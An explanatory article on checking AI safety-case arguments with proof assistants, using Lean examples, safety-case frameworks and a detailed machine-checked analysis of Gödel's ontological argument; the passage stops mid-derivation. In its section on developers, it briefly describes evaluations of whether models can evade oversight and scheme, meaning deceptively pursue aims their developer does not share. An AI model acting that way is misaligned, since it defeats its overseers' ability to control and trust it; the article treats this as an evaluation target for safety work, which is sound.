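# Can interactive theorem provers check the arguments in AI safety cases?

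## Proof assistants, safety cases and what checking an argument means

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person or another program. Isabelle, Lean, PVS and Rocq (formerly Coq) are well-known examples. Mathematicians use them to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that a chip or a program meets its specification. A smaller group of philosophers and logicians has tried them on arguments written in ordinary prose, including arguments for the existence of God, to check whether the conclusions follow from the stated premises.

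A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The nuclear industry and other safety-critical industries have written safety cases for decades, and developers of advanced AI have started to do the same. They can be long and rest on many assumptions, and reviewers can miss a gap in the reasoning. A proof assistant rejects any conclusion that does not follow from the premises it is given. How much that would help depends on which parts of the safety case the proof assistant checks.

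### Premises, validity and soundness

Take a very short argument:

1. Every system that passed the review is safe.
2. System A passed the review.
3. Therefore, system A is safe.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises and line 3 is the conclusion. The argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if both premises are true. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. If the reviewers once passed a system that went on to injure someone, line 1 is false and the argument is valid but unsound. System A may still be safe for other reasons.

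To logicians, an argument is valid if no situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. A situation is a collection of objects, together with a specification of which objects each predicate applies to. A situation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false is called a countermodel. (Logicians call situations "models", a usage unrelated to AI models.) Without line 1, the argument above has a simple countermodel, a situation containing a single system that passed the review and is unsafe. Line 1 is a bridge premise, one that links the evidence to the claim. Writers of prose often leave out bridge premises because they seem too obvious to state.

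In Lean the argument looks like this:

```
axiom AISystem : Type
axiom Passed : AISystem → Prop
axiom Safe : AISystem → Prop
axiom a : AISystem

axiom p1 : ∀ x, Passed x → Safe x
axiom p2 : Passed a

theorem conclusion : Safe a := p1 a p2
```

The first four lines introduce a type of thing, two properties that such things may have, and a name for one such thing. The lines labeled `p1` and `p2` are the premises, where `∀ x` means "for every x" and the arrow in `p1` means "if … then". The last line states the conclusion and gives its proof after `:=`.

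`Passed` and `Safe` are uninterpreted predicates. The file doesn't define what a review involves or which harms would make a system unsafe, so the axioms alone determine what anyone can prove with them. If `Safe` were renamed `Purple` throughout, Lean would still accept the proof. Only a human reader connects the symbols to real systems and can therefore notice that `Safe` means one thing in the first premise and something weaker in the conclusion.

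### Kernels, provers and model finders

A proof assistant uses a small core program, the kernel, to accept or reject proofs. In the example, the kernel has two steps to check. Premise `p1` holds for every system, so it holds for `a`, which gives "if `a` passed, then `a` is safe". Together with `p2`, this gives "`a` is safe", which matches the stated conclusion. If the author had offered `p2` alone as the proof, the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel checks a proof with a million steps in the same way. Unless the kernel has a bug, it therefore makes no difference whether a careful logician or an unreliable program wrote the proof.

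An automated prover, unlike a kernel, takes premises and a conclusion and searches for a proof. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool, for instance, sends a problem to several external provers and tries to rebuild any proof they find in a form that Isabelle's kernel can check. A failed search does not show that the argument is invalid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every argument in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether the argument is valid.

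A model finder searches for a small situation in which given statements are all true. If the user supplies the premises together with the denial of the conclusion, any situation it finds is a countermodel, which shows that the argument is invalid. If the user supplies the premises alone, finding one shows that they are consistent, meaning that they can all be true together.

Consistency matters because anything follows from contradictory premises. We could add to the example the premises that no system with internet access is safe and that system A has internet access. Neither looks alarming, but the four premises together imply both that system A is safe and that it is not, and the kernel will accept a proof of either. Such a theorem is vacuous, meaning that it holds only because no situation satisfies its assumptions. The kernel does not detect this. An automated prover may derive the contradiction.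 A model finder will find no situation that satisfies the premises, which is a reason for suspicion but usually not proof, since most model finders try only finite situations up to some size.

### What a safety case contains

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. This definition is common, and the British government's AI Security Institute quotes it in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024). "Valid" has its everyday sense here, close to "well-founded", which covers much more than logical validity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Carmakers, healthcare providers and those responsible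 for high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Safety cases suit regulators who set a goal and leave the developer to argue that a particular design meets it. Engineers are supposed to start the safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning by which a claim breaks down into sub-claims, and circles hold the evidence at the bottom. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use GSN for AI. They begin with the claim that a set of AI systems will not cause a catastrophe and divide it into claims about particular outcomes. In outline, with two of their sub-claims and some illustrative evidence:

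```
Goal 1: The AI systems will not cause a catastrophe
  Strategy: argue over each unacceptable outcome
    Goal 2: The model weights will not leave the server
      Evidence: security tests
    Goal 3: The AI systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction
      Evidence: capability evaluations
```

Goals 2 and 3 do not imply Goal 1 without the further premise that the outcomes they rule out are the only routes to catastrophe. If K stands for "the systems cause a catastrophe", W for "the weights leave the server" and D for "the systems develop such weapons", that premise is K → (W ∨ D), meaning that if there is a catastrophe, then W or D is true. Adding the premise makes the argument valid. Without it, a model finder returns a counterexample in which K is true but W and D are false, so the catastrophe happens by another route. An engineer may well read the missing premise into the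 strategy box, but a proof assistant accepts the argument only if the author writes the premise down, which lets others ask whether it is true.

Another notation, Claims–Arguments–Evidence, has an explicit place for the bridge. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument in this notation as the rule that connects evidence and sub-claims to the claim under investigation. In practice, the argument can be missing. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

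Their own paper contains another example. They reconstruct the rationale for AI safety cases roughly as follows. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases, and those industries provide techniques that carry over to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), so developers should use safety cases for frontier AI. This argument is logically invalid because it lacks two premises: that safety cases are among the techniques that carry over, and that developers should use whatever techniques do. Both are plausible, but the first is close to what they dispute, since they think that AI researchers have adopted the method's name without much of its substance.

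A more basic worry about applying deductive logic here is that AI safety arguments are often inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Lee and colleagues observe that safety arguments in traditional engineering typically run deductively from a precise specification, whereas AI developers discover what a system can do after training it, and often infer safety from tests or from comparison with a baseline. These arguments can still be made deductive by writing the doubtful step as a premise, for example "a system that does no worse than the baseline is acceptably safe". The argument is then valid, and the remaining doubt is about that premise, which reviewers can dispute. The computer scientist John Rushby has proposed machine checking of safety cases along these lines.

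### Four kinds of argument about AI

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer might use into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the AI systems could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even without monitoring.
- **Control:** the AI systems could not cause it given the restrictions and monitoring in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the AI systems could cause it but will not, because they reliably behave as intended.
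- **Deference:** AI advisors at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the AI systems pose no catastrophic risk.

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. The premises get harder to test further down the list. Evaluators can support an inability argument by showing that a model fails at tasks, but they must also assume that they drew out its full abilities. A trustworthiness argument needs a premise about how the model will behave in circumstances no evaluator has tried.

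### Who writes and asks for AI safety cases

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes safety cases part of company policy. A "supplemental safety case" informs the assessment of remaining risk for any model that reaches a Critical Capability Level, a threshold at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. This version dates from April and was still the latest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google DeepMind researchers have also published a worked safety case, *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, which tests whether Gemini models can reason about their own deployment and get around oversight. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests very likely cannot succeed at scheming, which means deceptively pursuing aims its developer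 does not share. That conditional is the bridge premise of an inability argument, and the words "very likely" show that the researchers do not regard it as certain.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends the idea to training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star", because OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review procedure in more detail. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any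 of them can veto the run. The procedure relies on people to find defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim or an inference.

Anthropic uses different terms. Before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it required an "affirmative case" about misalignment risks once its models crossed a certain threshold in AI research ability. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for specific claims, such as that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports, in which it sets out its reasoning about capabilities, threats and mitigations together. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

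No such body has that power in Britain. AISI announced in 2024 that it would write "sketches" of safety cases for models more capable than those then available, and its researchers have since published several, but it is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The gaps it lists include the absence of safety evidence before release and of independent verification of developers' safety claims. So for now, the main readers of an AI safety case are the company that wrote it and any outsiders it invites.

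### Software, arguments and premises

"Formally verifying AI safety" can mean different things. One is to prove that a piece of software has a certain property, as researchers did when they used Rocq to prove that CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, preserves the behavior of the programs it translates. Some researchers hope for comparable proofs about AI systems, but AISI noted in 2024 that most frontier developers were not using such methods and that it was unclear whether they would scale. Another is to check the argument in a safety case, which demands much less. The proof assistant needs no access to the AI system, its code or its weights, because it checks a text about the system. The check shows only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

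Whether the premises are true is a matter for security tests, evaluations and expert judgment. Logic nevertheless constrains the answer. If premises contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and a machine can establish this without any evidence about the world, though it cannot tell which one to give up. A valid argument also limits how much doubt can reach the conclusion. The conclusion can be false only if some premise is false, so

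P(conclusion false) ≤ P(P₁ false) + … + P(Pₙ false).

Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. A valid argument with ten premises guarantees that the risk stays within this ceiling if each premise has at most a 0.01% chance of being false. If each has a 1% chance of being false, the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 90% likely to be true. An invalid argument provides no such guarantee, even if its premises are certain.

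A proof assistant can also report which premises a proof used. In Lean, the command `#print axioms conclusion` lists everything that the small theorem above depends on, and a premise missing from the list was not used in that proof. In a safety case with hundreds of claims, such a list would show reviewers which statements the conclusion depends on. They would still have to find out whether those statements are true, and AISI expects most of the crucial details of an AI safety case to depend on scientific debate about experiments and their results.

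## Putting a modal argument into a proof assistant: Gödel's ontological argument

Safety arguments often depend on what a system could or could not do. Modal logic adds symbols for "necessarily" and "possibly" to first-order logic, which has none for "could". The modal argument that researchers have examined most closely with proof assistants is Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, which aims to show that God necessarily exists. Gödel wrote it as a list of axioms and definitions, so it was easier to formalize than most philosophical arguments. He still left some choices open, and whether the conclusion follows depends on a few of them.

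According to Benzmüller and Scott's *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (2025), Gödel asked Dana Scott, a logician then at Princeton, in spring 1970 to preserve some notes on the argument in confidence. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version to a seminar, word spread, and many commentaries followed. Most formal work starts from Scott's version because Gödel's 1970 wording turned out to be inconsistent. Christoph Benzmüller, a computer scientist, and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo, a logician, reported a machine check of Scott's version in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013).

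### Scott's axioms and theorems

The argument's one undefined notion is a positive property, roughly one that a perfect being should have. The symbol P for "positive" is an uninterpreted predicate, like `Safe` in the earlier Lean example. In the table, □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly". Lines starting with A are axioms, lines starting with D are definitions, and the rest are theorems. The letters φ and ψ stand for any properties, and x stands for any individual.

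| Line | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive | P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ) |
| A2 | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive | P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x)) → P(ψ) |
| T1 | Every positive property possibly has an instance | P(φ) → ◇∃x φ(x) |
| D1 | A Godlike being is one that has every positive property | G(x) ↔ ∀φ(P(φ) → φ(x)) |
| A3 | Being Godlike is positive | P(G) |
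| C | Possibly, there is a Godlike being | ◇∃x G(x) |
| A4 | Positive properties are necessarily positive | P(φ) → □P(φ) |
| D2 | An essence of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies every property of x | φ ess x ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y))) |
| T2 | Being Godlike is an essence of any Godlike being | G(x) → G ess x |
| D3 | x has necessary existence if every essence of x necessarily has an instance | NE(x) ↔ ∀φ(φ ess x → □∃y φ(y)) |
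| A5 | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) |
| L1 | If there is a Godlike being, there necessarily is one | ∃x G(x) → □∃x G(x) |
| L2 | If there possibly is a Godlike being, there necessarily is one | ◇∃x G(x) → □∃x G(x) |
| T3 | Necessarily, there is a Godlike being | □∃x G(x) |

The early steps are short. To prove T1, suppose that φ is positive but nothing could have it. Then it is necessarily, though vacuously, true that whatever has φ also lacks φ. By A2, the negation of φ is positive, which contradicts A1. C follows from T1 and A3.

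To prove T2, take a Godlike being and any property ψ that it has. If ψ were not positive, its negation would be positive by A1, and the being would have the negation too, which is a contradiction. So ψ is positive, and by A4 it is necessarily positive. By D1, anything Godlike therefore necessarily has ψ. Being Godlike thus necessarily implies every property of the being, as D2 requires of an essence.

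L1 combines this with A5. A Godlike being has every positive property, including necessary existence. Being Godlike is one of its essences, so by D3 something Godlike necessarily exists. The step from L1 to L2 is the only one that depends on the choice of modal logic.

### Embedding modal logic in higher-order logic

Isabelle/HOL, the form of Isabelle that Benzmüller and his colleagues mostly use, is based on higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. It has no □ ("necessarily") or ◇ ("possibly"). Whether "A and B" is true depends only on the truth values of A and B, but whether □A or ◇A is true depends on more than the truth value of A. For example, "Seven is prime" and "Paris is the capital of France" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true.

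The usual semantics of modal logic gets around this with possible worlds, which are alternative ways things could be. An accessibility relation fixes which worlds count as possible from the standpoint of which others. Benzmüller and the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson turned this semantics into a set of definitions that a proof assistant can use directly. A proposition becomes a function from worlds to truth values. "It is raining", for example, becomes the function that returns "true" for the worlds where it is raining and "false" for the others. With `r w v` for "world v is accessible from world w" and `λw.` for "the function that takes w to", the main definitions are:

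```
¬φ       :=  λw. ¬ φ w
φ ∧ ψ    :=  λw. φ w ∧ ψ w
φ → ψ    :=  λw. φ w → ψ w
∃x. φ x  :=  λw. ∃x. φ x w
□φ       :=  λw. ∀v. r w v → φ v
◇φ       :=  λw. ∃v. r w v ∧ φ v
⌊φ⌋      :=  ∀w. φ w
```

The symbols on the left belong to modal logic and those on the right to ordinary higher-order logic. "Necessarily φ" is true at w if φ is true at every world accessible from w, and "possibly φ" is true at w if φ is true at one of them. The brackets in the last line mean that φ is valid, or true at every world. Unfolding the definitions turns the conclusion of Scott's argument, ⌊□∃x. G x⌋, into

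∀w ∀v (r w v → ∃x G x v),

which contains no modal symbols. Nobody has to write a special prover for modal logic, because existing provers and model finders for higher-order logic can work on the translated text.

*Gödel's God in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2025) uses this embedding and assumes that each axiom is valid, meaning true in every world and not only the actual one. The automated prover LEO-II found proofs of T1, C, T2 and T3 from the axioms and the theorems already proved, and Isabelle's kernel checked rebuilt versions. The model finder Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent. A single world containing one Godlike individual satisfies them all. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo also formalized the argument in Coq, writing the proof steps by hand, and *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) adds a version in Lean.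 A fault in one proof assistant is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

A subtler worry about the translation is that it allows instances of the axioms that Gödel and Scott could not have written down. In higher-order logic, the function λu. u = w is true at world w and nowhere else, but no formula in the modal language of the argument picks out a single world like this. If a prover substitutes such a function for φ in an axiom, the kernel accepts the substitution because it is correct in higher-order logic, and the theorem's wording does not show that it was used.

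Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, checked how much this matters. He wrote a detector that examines every term substituted for a proposition or property in a proof, and applied it to the 427 facts in the formalization behind his 2025 paper with Scott. It certified the existing proofs of 313 facts, and each of the other 114 now has another proof that passes. None of the original proofs had relied on naming a world; a prover had happened to introduce the flagged terms. So the embedding did prove theorems of the intended logic here, but establishing this took a separate audit.

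### From possible to necessary existence

Everything up to L1 holds in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, which assumes nothing about which worlds are accessible from which. L2 needs more:

```
1.  ∃x G(x)    →  □∃x G(x)      this is L1
2.  ◇∃x G(x)   →  ◇□∃x G(x)     from 1
3.  ◇□∃x G(x)  →  ∃x G(x)       what is possibly necessary is true
4.  ◇∃x G(x)   →  □∃x G(x)      from 2, 3 and 1
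```

Line 2 holds because L1 is true at every world, so if some accessible world contains a Godlike being, it is necessary at that world that there is one. Line 3 is an instance of the principle ◇□p → p, which holds if accessibility is symmetric, meaning that w is accessible from v whenever v is accessible from w.

In terms of possible worlds, C means that some world v, accessible from our world w, contains a Godlike being. By L1, every world accessible from v contains one too. If accessibility is symmetric, w is among those worlds, so our world contains a Godlike being. By L1 again, so does every world accessible from w, which is T3.

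Adding symmetry to K gives the logic KB. Discussions of the argument have usually assumed S5, in which accessibility is also reflexive (every world is accessible from itself) and transitive (whatever is accessible from an accessible world is itself accessible). S5 shortens the argument by allowing a step straight from "possibly necessary" to "necessary", but the argument doesn't need it. In the Isabelle text of Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, symmetry appears as a separate axiom just before T3. Only T3 and a corollary, that a Godlike being actually exists, use it. They were surprised that the corollary does not require reflexivity, since one usually gets from "necessarily p" to "p" by assuming that every world can access itself. Here the proof goes through v and back, so it doesn't need that assumption.

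The finding strengthens the argument a little, because a philosopher who doubts S5 because of transitivity (in effect, the claim that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary) has no objection to this step. Annika Kanckos and Woltzenlogel Paleo also wrote a KB proof by hand, in an explicit system of modal inference rules.

Without symmetry, the argument fails at the last step. For K, Benzmüller and Scott report a countermodel found by Nitpick, with one individual and two worlds:

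```
accessible from i1:  i1
accessible from i2:  i1, i2

i1:  the individual exists and is Godlike
i2:  the individual does not exist and is not Godlike
```

All five axioms are true at both worlds. A Godlike being is possible at i2, because i2 can access i1, but i2 can also access itself and contains no such being, so T3 is false there. Accessibility is not symmetric, because i1 cannot access i2. It is reflexive and transitive, so this is also a countermodel in the logic S4, and those two properties are not enough to prove T3 without symmetry.

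Even the need for symmetry depends on the wording of one axiom. Gödel assumed that the conjunction of positive properties is positive, rather than assuming A3, and a footnote extends this to any number of properties. A3 follows, since being Godlike means having all the positive properties. Scott took A3 itself as the axiom because the proof seemed to use the conjunction principle only to derive A3. In 2025 Benzmüller and Scott could neither prove T3 in S4 from Gödel's stronger principle nor find a countermodel.

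Benzmüller settled the question in *Proofs Without Nominals*. With the conjunction principle in place of A3, T3 holds even in K. Suppose that world w contains no Godlike being. Benzmüller defines a collection of properties that is empty at worlds without a Godlike being and contains both "Godlike" and "not Godlike" at worlds with one. Everything has all the properties in an empty collection, and nothing has two contradictory properties. Everything therefore has the conjunction of the collection at worlds without a Godlike being, and nothing has it at worlds with one. At w the collection is empty, so all its members are trivially positive, and by the conjunction principle their conjunction is positive too. But the conjunction necessarily implies not being Godlike, so by A2 not being Godlike is also positive, which contradicts A1 and A3.

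An argument from an empty conjunction will persuade few readers, and it doesn't persuade Benzmüller. He restricts the principle to conjunctions of at least two different properties, which he considers a more natural reading of Gödel's footnote, and shows that T3 still follows in S4. Whether the argument needs symmetry thus depends on which of two ways is used to write what looks like the same assumption.

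### Which individuals the quantifiers range over

"There is a Godlike being" can mean that one exists at the world in question, or only that there is one among all the individuals that exist at some world or other. Possibilist quantifiers range over all possible individuals. Actualist quantifiers range over those that exist at the world of evaluation, and the embedding defines them by adding a condition:

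```
∀ᴱx. φ x  :=  λw. ∀x. (x exists at w) → φ x w
∃ᴱx. φ x  :=  λw. ∃x. (x exists at w) ∧ φ x w
```

The choice between possibilist and actualist quantifiers affects which inferences are valid. The step from "everyone is necessarily mortal" to "necessarily, everyone is mortal" is valid with possibilist quantifiers, which range over the same individuals at every world. It fails with actualist quantifiers, because another world may contain an additional person who is immortal. This inference is the Barcan formula, named after Ruth Barcan Marcus. Benzmüller and Scott use it to test that their definitions behave as intended.

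The choice also affects the strength of the conclusion. With a possibilist quantifier, T3 leaves open whether the Godlike being exists at our world or is merely a possible individual that is Godlike here. Benzmüller and Scott therefore state the conclusion with an actualist quantifier, which does not presuppose that anything exists. They repeated the check with actualist quantifiers for individuals, with possibilist ones, and with a mixture proposed by the philosopher C. Anthony Anderson. Scott's argument is valid in all three settings, and symmetry is the only part of S5 it uses.

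### Modal collapse

Besides T3, Scott's axioms imply φ → □φ for every proposition φ, so whatever is true is necessarily true. For example, if it rained in Vienna this morning, it could not have failed to rain. Philosophers call this modal collapse. Jordan Howard Sobel first pointed it out in 1987, according to *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022).

The derivation relies on turning propositions into properties. For any proposition Q, there is a property of "being such that Q", which everything has at worlds where Q is true and nothing has at worlds where Q is false.

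1. Suppose Q is true at world w. By the argument above, w contains a Godlike being.
2. Since Q is true at w, this being has the property of being such that Q.
3. By T2, being Godlike necessarily implies every property of the being. At every accessible world, anything Godlike therefore has the property of being such that Q.
4. By T3, every accessible world contains something Godlike. So Q is true at every accessible world, which means that Q is necessary.

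When Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo tried this in Isabelle, the automated prover Satallax reported a proof, but the tools could not rebuild it in a form that the kernel could check. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, published later by Benzmüller and Scott (2026), contains a short proof that Isabelle accepts and that cites symmetry explicitly. Without Scott's axioms, Nitpick finds a two-world countermodel to φ → □φ, so the embedding does not cause the collapse.

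Many critics treat the collapse as a refutation, since it leaves no contingent truths and, on some readings, no free will. Srećko Kovač has argued that Gödel may have intended the collapse, and Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that he did. Logic alone doesn't settle which response is right, but it does show that anyone who accepts that some truths are contingent must give up one of the axioms or definitions, or some part of the modal logic.

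### Variants that avoid the collapse

Each of the known repairs interferes with "being such that Q" at a different point. Anderson, in 1990, changed the axioms and definitions. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, give his version in full:

- A1 becomes weaker. If a property is positive, its negation is not, but both may fail to be positive.
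- A Godlike being is one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones. It may have other properties, but only contingently.
- An essence of x necessarily implies exactly those properties that x has necessarily.

If Q is contingent, a Godlike being has the property of being such that Q, but does not have it necessarily. Its essence no longer needs to imply that property, so step 3 of the derivation fails. The conclusion still follows in KB, and Nitpick finds a situation with two worlds and two individuals in which the axioms are true and the collapse is false.

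In Scott's version, "positive" applies to a property as a concept, which may pick out different individuals at different worlds. In the logician Melvin Fitting's 2002 version, it applies to the set of individuals that the concept picks out. At a world where Q is true, "being such that Q" picks out everybody, but belonging to that set at another world doesn't tell us whether Q is true there. Benzmüller (2022) reports in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* that Fitting's and Anderson's variants both passed the machine check and that neither implies the collapse.

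Kovač and the logician Petr Hájek explored another way out by denying that "being such that Q" is a property. Isabelle's higher-order logic includes a principle called comprehension, under which any condition one can write down defines a property. Kovač restricts comprehension so that a proposition such as "it rained in Vienna" cannot by itself define a property of individuals. Gödel's axioms stay the same, but the general collapse no longer follows.

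Benzmüller's own repair came out of experiments with the provers. They had shown that the positive properties in Scott's version form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter. At each world, the collection contains the property that everything has and excludes the property that nothing has. It contains any property that one of its members implies and the conjunction of any two members. Of every property and its negation, it contains exactly one. Benzmüller (2020), in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists*, took this structure as a starting axiom and then removed whatever the proof didn't need. A4, A5 and the definitions of essence and necessary existence all turned out to be dispensable. In the form he gave in 2022, three axioms remain:

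- Being different from oneself is not a positive property.
- Whatever a positive property implies is positive.
- Being Godlike is a positive property.

The proof takes a few lines and needs only K. Suppose that some positive property has no instance at world w. Then everything at w that has the property is also different from itself, because nothing there has it. So being different from oneself would be positive, which the opening axiom excludes. Every positive property, including being Godlike, therefore has an instance at w. The same holds at every world, so a Godlike being necessarily exists. Nitpick finds a two-world model in which these axioms are true and the collapse is false.

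In the simpler version, whether a property is positive depends on what exists. Scott's A2 concerns what a property necessarily implies, whereas here the implication need only hold at the world in question. If there happen to be no unicorns, being a unicorn implies being different from oneself, so it is not positive. Anyone who doubts that there is a Godlike being therefore has an equally good reason to doubt that being Godlike is positive. Scott's version at least lets a skeptic accept A3 before taking a view on whether such a being exists.

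Odifreddi and Gomes (2026) argued that these repairs don't address the underlying problem, because collapse occurs in any theory in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, answered with an S5 counterexample that has two worlds, each accessible from both, and one individual, which exists at both. The positive properties at a world are those that the individual has there. They form an ultrafilter, and the individual is Godlike at both worlds. Let Q be a proposition that is true at only one of the worlds. Then Q is true there without being necessary, so there is no collapse.

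A4, the assumption that positive properties are necessarily positive, fails in this situation. The property "being such that Q" is positive where Q is true and not positive where Q is false, so it is not necessarily positive. Benzmüller proves that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world, A4 is equivalent to modal collapse, even in K. Under that condition, "being such that Q" is positive at exactly the worlds where Q is true, so A4 makes every truth necessary. Conversely, modal collapse trivially implies A4. Anyone who wants to keep both the ultrafilter and contingent truths must therefore reject A4. Isabelle's kernel checked both the counterexample and the equivalence.

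### When the verdict depends on the logic

The machine confirmed a conditional statement, that if A1 to A5 are true at every world and accessibility is symmetric, then a Godlike being necessarily exists. Symmetry is a further premise, though no sentence in the prose corresponds to it. Benzmüller and Scott note that Gödel's manuscript gives only partial information about the logic he had in mind, so whoever formalizes the argument has to supply the rest.

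Whether the extra premise is acceptable depends on what "necessarily" means. Benzmüller and Scott call symmetry rather uncontroversial, and it is for the broad sense of necessity that metaphysicians usually intend. For other senses it is plainly false. Suppose "necessarily" means "from now on, always" and "possibly" means "at some time from now on". A glacier may one day be gone for good, so it is possibly necessary that the glacier is gone, but it does not follow that the glacier is gone today. The K countermodel therefore refutes any version of Gödel's argument that uses "necessarily" in this temporal sense, but not Gödel's own.

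A result is better evidence about the prose argument if it holds under every plausible formalization choice. Scott's argument is valid under all three treatments of quantifiers, so an objection to its validity cannot rest on that ambiguity alone. The collapse also follows under all three. This counts against the argument for anyone who believes in contingent truths, although they may blame comprehension, which belongs to the logic, instead of an axiom. The repaired variants are different arguments. Anderson's version is valid and avoids the collapse, but it changes an axiom and two definitions, so it doesn't defend the argument Scott presented.

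When the result depends on the choice, the prose is incomplete and its author has to say more. The dispute between Hájek and Anderson is an example. Hájek claimed that A4 and A5 follow from the other axioms of Anderson's version. Anderson and Michael Gettings replied that this holds only if the same individuals exist at every world, which was not the intended reading. Hájek appears to have accepted the reply. Benzmüller and colleagues checked both readings and found that the two axioms follow either way, so Hájek's original claim was correct. They also tried a mixture of quantifiers that Anderson had suggested in a footnote. With that mixture, A5 no longer follows, and Nitpick found a countermodel to the conclusion.

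That countermodel may not apply to Anderson's position. Benzmüller and colleagues describe the mixture as having actualist quantifiers in the definition of essence and in the conclusion, but the passage from Anderson that Benzmüller and Scott quote puts them in the definition of necessary existence and in the conclusion. With Anderson's placement, the conclusion does follow in S5. A being that is Godlike at one world is Godlike, and has necessary existence, at every accessible world, and necessary existence, defined with actualist quantifiers, requires something Godlike to exist there. If the researchers tested the version they describe, the countermodel is correct but concerns a position that Anderson did not take. Nitpick could not have detected this mismatch, because it receives only the formulas.

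AI safety cases leave similar gaps. An inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues use the term, has to show that AI systems could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. In modal logic, "could not" means that the outcome happens at no accessible world, and the accessible worlds are the settings that the developer regards as realistic. The developer has to list these settings before a proof assistant can check the argument, and reviewers can then dispute the list like any other premise.

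## Contradictions that proof tools found in philosophical premises

An argument whose premises contradict each other is trivially valid, because every conclusion follows from them. Gödel's own 1970 version of the ontological argument has contradictory premises. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, nobody noticed this until 2013, when the automated prover LEO-II derived a contradiction from the premises. Philosophers and logicians had by then discussed the argument for about forty years, though much of that discussion started from Scott's version, which is consistent.

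The contradiction comes from one difference between the two texts. Both require an essence of x to imply, necessarily, every property that x has. Scott also requires x to have the essence:

```
Gödel, 1970:  φ ess x  ↔  ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y)))
Scott:        φ ess x  ↔  φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y)))
```

The extra clause looks like a formality, because anyone would expect the essence of a thing to be one of its properties.

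### How the contradiction arises

Consider the property of being different from oneself, which nothing could have. Gödel's premises include A1, A2, A5 and D3 from Scott's list, under other labels. Together with Gödel's definition of essence, they lead to a contradiction:

1. Nothing at any world is different from itself. It is therefore vacuously true, at every world, that whatever is different from itself has any property you like. By Gödel's definition, being different from oneself is an essence of everything.
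2. By D3, a thing has necessary existence only if each of its essences necessarily has an instance. So if anything has necessary existence, then necessarily something is different from itself.
3. By A5, necessary existence is positive. By T1, which follows from A1 and A2, every positive property possibly has an instance. So some accessible world v contains a thing that has necessary existence.
4. By step 2, every world accessible from v contains something that is different from itself. No world does, so no world is accessible from v.
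5. The premises are true at v too. By A5 and T1, necessary existence possibly has an instance there, so some world is accessible from v. This contradicts step 4.

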